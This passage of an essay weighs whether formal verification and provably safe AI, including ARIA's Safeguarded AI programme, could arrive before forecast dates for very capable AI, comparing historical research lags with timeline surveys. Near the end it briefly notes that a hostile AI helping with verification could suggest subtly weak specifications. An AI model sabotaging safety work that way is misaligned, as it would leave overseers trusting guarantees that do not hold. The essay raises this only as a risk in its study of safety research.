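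Ammann thinks an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. A real grid has thousands of variables, and nobody could write down by hand a function that certifies its stability. She finds it more promising to train a second network to act as the certificate, because checking a certificate is far easier than finding one.

In *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, Max Tegmark describes a way to avoid verifying the network itself. In his example, an automated method took a network that had learned to add numbers and produced Python code that did the same job. His group then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The method is attractive for networks that have learned a short algorithm, but a network that recognises faces may not contain one.

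Certified learned controllers are less mature than verified software. Safeguarded AI originally promised one that would beat uncertified controllers in simulation, but ARIA cancelled the award that was to pay for it. Ammann still wants to move on to physical systems as the tools improve. Her reading list includes a 2021 paper on proving that learned Lyapunov functions are valid. If the idea dates from that paper, a lag of 11 to 23 years would end between 2032 and 2044.

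### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

The grid example assumes that the disturbance never exceeds 0.1. If a storm raises it to 0.6, the drift can reach 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.3, and the blackout happens despite the proof. Engineers know enough about grids to choose a generous limit, but nobody knows what the limit should be for many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers.

In DNA synthesis, for example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could verify that the risk of someone misusing a given sequence stays below a set limit. This would require a model of how molecules cause disease. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that such proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

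Even with an accurate model, a buyer would have to know that the synthesiser in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. Defenders of the approach reply that engineers can design machines to be easy to verify. There is some evidence for this, since Rockwell Collins needed much less time per instruction to verify a processor it had designed for verification. But engineers can't simplify the human body the way they can simplify a processor.

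Dalrymple's conditions for early applications exclude such cases. Scientists should already understand the problem well and be able to measure it well enough, and small errors in the starting data should not ruin the prediction. Balancing a grid meets these conditions much better than predicting the effects of a new virus does.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) expresses doubt that anyone could prove a general AI safe, even if it were safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that such a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This matters little for a grid, whose engineers don't depend on the newest physics. The paper also quotes a more serious worry, another researcher's intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible.

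*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent should learn a world model, which predicts its surroundings, and at the same time build a simpler description that a computer can analyse formally. Researchers can measure the error of such a simplification in some settings, but the paper presents the combination as a vision for the field. This by-product is therefore roughly at Redwine and Riddle's second phase, in which researchers are still formulating the idea.

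### When might very capable AI arrive?

The earliest prominent date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, which OpenAI gives as its target in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). OpenAI also says it has already built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company makes its own measurements and benefits if people believe its claims, so March 2028 is better treated as an early possibility than as a neutral forecast.

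In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with roughly 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters on each question. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro quoted 2027 and 2032, depending on the definition. If those were the same two questions, the forecasts have changed little in three years.

Specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. The standard is demanding, since the AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance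 that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR, a nonprofit that measures this length, estimated that a model it tested in March 2026 could complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, with a 50% success rate. At that rate of doubling, the length would grow from 16 hours to about 2,000, or a working year, between July and November 2028. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the trend could slow down, so this is only a rough check on the earlier dates.

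These forecasts concern different events. An automated AI researcher need not be better than most lawyers, so it could well arrive years before general AI as the institute defines it. People with short timelines mostly worry about the automated researcher, since it could speed up everything that follows.

### The calculation

The table below compares possible arrival dates with one short, one medium and one long forecast. The lags of 11, 17 and 23 years are the shortest, average and longest that Redwine and Riddle found. The 7.5-year lag is their average time from a developed technology to wide availability. Differences are in calendar years.

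| Starting point and lag | Arrival | Compared with March 2028 | Compared with October 2032 | Compared with 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory from 2024, plus 11 years | 2035 | 7 years late | 3 years late | 15 years early |
| Theory from 2024, plus 17 years | 2041 | 13 years late | 9 years late | 9 years early |
| Theory from 2024, plus 23 years | 2047 | 19 years late | 15 years late | 3 years early |
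| Working tool in 2026, plus 7.5 years | 2034 | 6 years late | 2 years late | 16 years early |
| Project begun in 2026, plus 6 years (Astrée from the first talks with Airbus) | 2032 | 4 years late | Same year | 18 years early |
| Project begun in 2026, plus 3 years (Astrée from the start of programming) | 2029 | 1 year late | 3 years early | 21 years early |

The first three rows apply to guarantees that depend on world models. In all three, the guarantees would arrive too late for the short and medium forecasts but in time for the long one. The 7.5-year row applies to AI-written verified software meant for many organisations to buy, and the last two rows apply when a single customer works closely with the researchers. A company that started building on existing verified components in 2026 could plausibly take only three years, because NIO did.

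Counting from 2024, the year of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, is generous to the research because some of its ideas are much older. The paper points out that the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon published in 1961, arguably already had separate parts for the world model, the specification and the verifier. Proof-carrying code dates from 1998, and a 17-year lag would have brought it to market by 2015, but the global hardware standard that Tegmark and Omohundro want for it still does not exist. The world-model approach could also be one of the techniques that never reach use.

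AI may make the dates earlier. Suppose it does the work ten times faster but does not shorten the 40% of the 17 years spent on review, certification and installation. The lag is then 6.8 + 10.2/10 = 7.8 years, and the guarantees arrive around the end of 2031. If AI does not shorten 75% of the lag, which is closer to the estimate from ordinary software releases, the lag is 12.75 + 4.25/10 = 13.2 years and the guarantees arrive in 2037. Both dates are slightly optimistic, because the calculations assume AI was already helping at full speed in 2024.

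In either case, the part of the 17 years that faster work wouldn't shorten is longer than four years, so no speedup would meet the March 2028 date. Even if the work took no time, that part would have to be less than about a quarter of the 17 years to meet the date.

If the short forecast is right, though, an automated AI researcher could also do research on verification, so the biggest speedup would come when people most needed the results. Ammann relies on AI in this way, and says the approach assumes that AI can help a great deal without anyone having to trust it blindly. But she considers it an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A hostile AI could suggest subtly weak specifications.

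### Is the gap as wide as it looks?

The calculation mostly measures the time to a product that many people can buy, but a handful of AI companies would need only a first use. They control their own servers and can change the software without an outside assessor, much like the browser makers that adopted verified cryptography within months. They also have more money than most of the customers in the earlier cases. This is a good argument that verified components, and perhaps AI-written verified software, could arrive in time. It doesn't apply to guarantees that depend on world models, because nobody has a tool ready for a first use. It also doesn't apply to power grids and water supplies, because protecting them would require the tools to spread to thousands of operators, which is much slower.

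A serious incident might create demand. The loss of Ariane 5 in 1996 led to PolySpace less than three years later, and Intel took about five years to bring its new methods into production after the Pentium bug. An incident in 2027 with a similar effect would bring results between 2030 and 2032. But in both cases the research was already well advanced, and an incident speeds up only research that is nearly ready. A company under pressure may also prefer a quick repair to a new method.

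Tegmark suggests in *Provably Safe AI* that selling general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is for drugs. Such a law would immediately create demand for these bounds. But nobody can produce them for general AI today, so the law would amount to a ban unless regulators accepted something weaker.

A slowdown in AI development could also give these projects more time. Two extra years would move the short forecast from 2028 to 2030 and the medium one from 2032 to 2034. The project modelled on Astrée's three years would then finish before the short date, and the 7.5-year tool would finish just in time for the medium one. World-model guarantees would still be at least five years late for the short forecast and at least one year late for the medium one. So a slowdown helps most with technology that is already close to use. It could help the rest indirectly, because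 in Dalrymple's model a shorter wait for verified AI makes both sides more willing to restrain themselves. But Ammann is less hopeful about international agreement, which suggests that nobody should count on this.

Some by-products would still be worth having if they came late. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and if there is a 60% chance that it arrives before 2034, a tool finished that year still has a 40% chance of being in time. Even after very capable AI arrives, people will have far more AI-written software to check, and developers may still be building better protections for the next, more capable system. The value of a late tool depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a verified firewall installed in 2034 can protect a water system from attacks in 2035, but better security can't recover a model that was stolen in 2029.

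It is harder to judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Safeguarded AI has £59 million for about three and a half years, or roughly £17 million a year. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an estimate that global spending on AI safety research would be less than $150 million in 2023, so one year of the programme's budget would have been at least a seventh of that total. Spending has probably grown since then, but the programme's budget could still have paid for a lot of other safety work. None of the programme's documents compares its expected benefits with those of the alternatives.

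The comparison also depends on what would happen without public money. ARIA cancelled the £18 million award because it expected AI companies to develop much of the same ability anyway, and the same reasoning applies to AI that writes proofs. Public money probably achieves more when spent on work that companies have little reason to fund, such as writing specifications for the control systems of old water plants or maintaining the proof tools after 2027.
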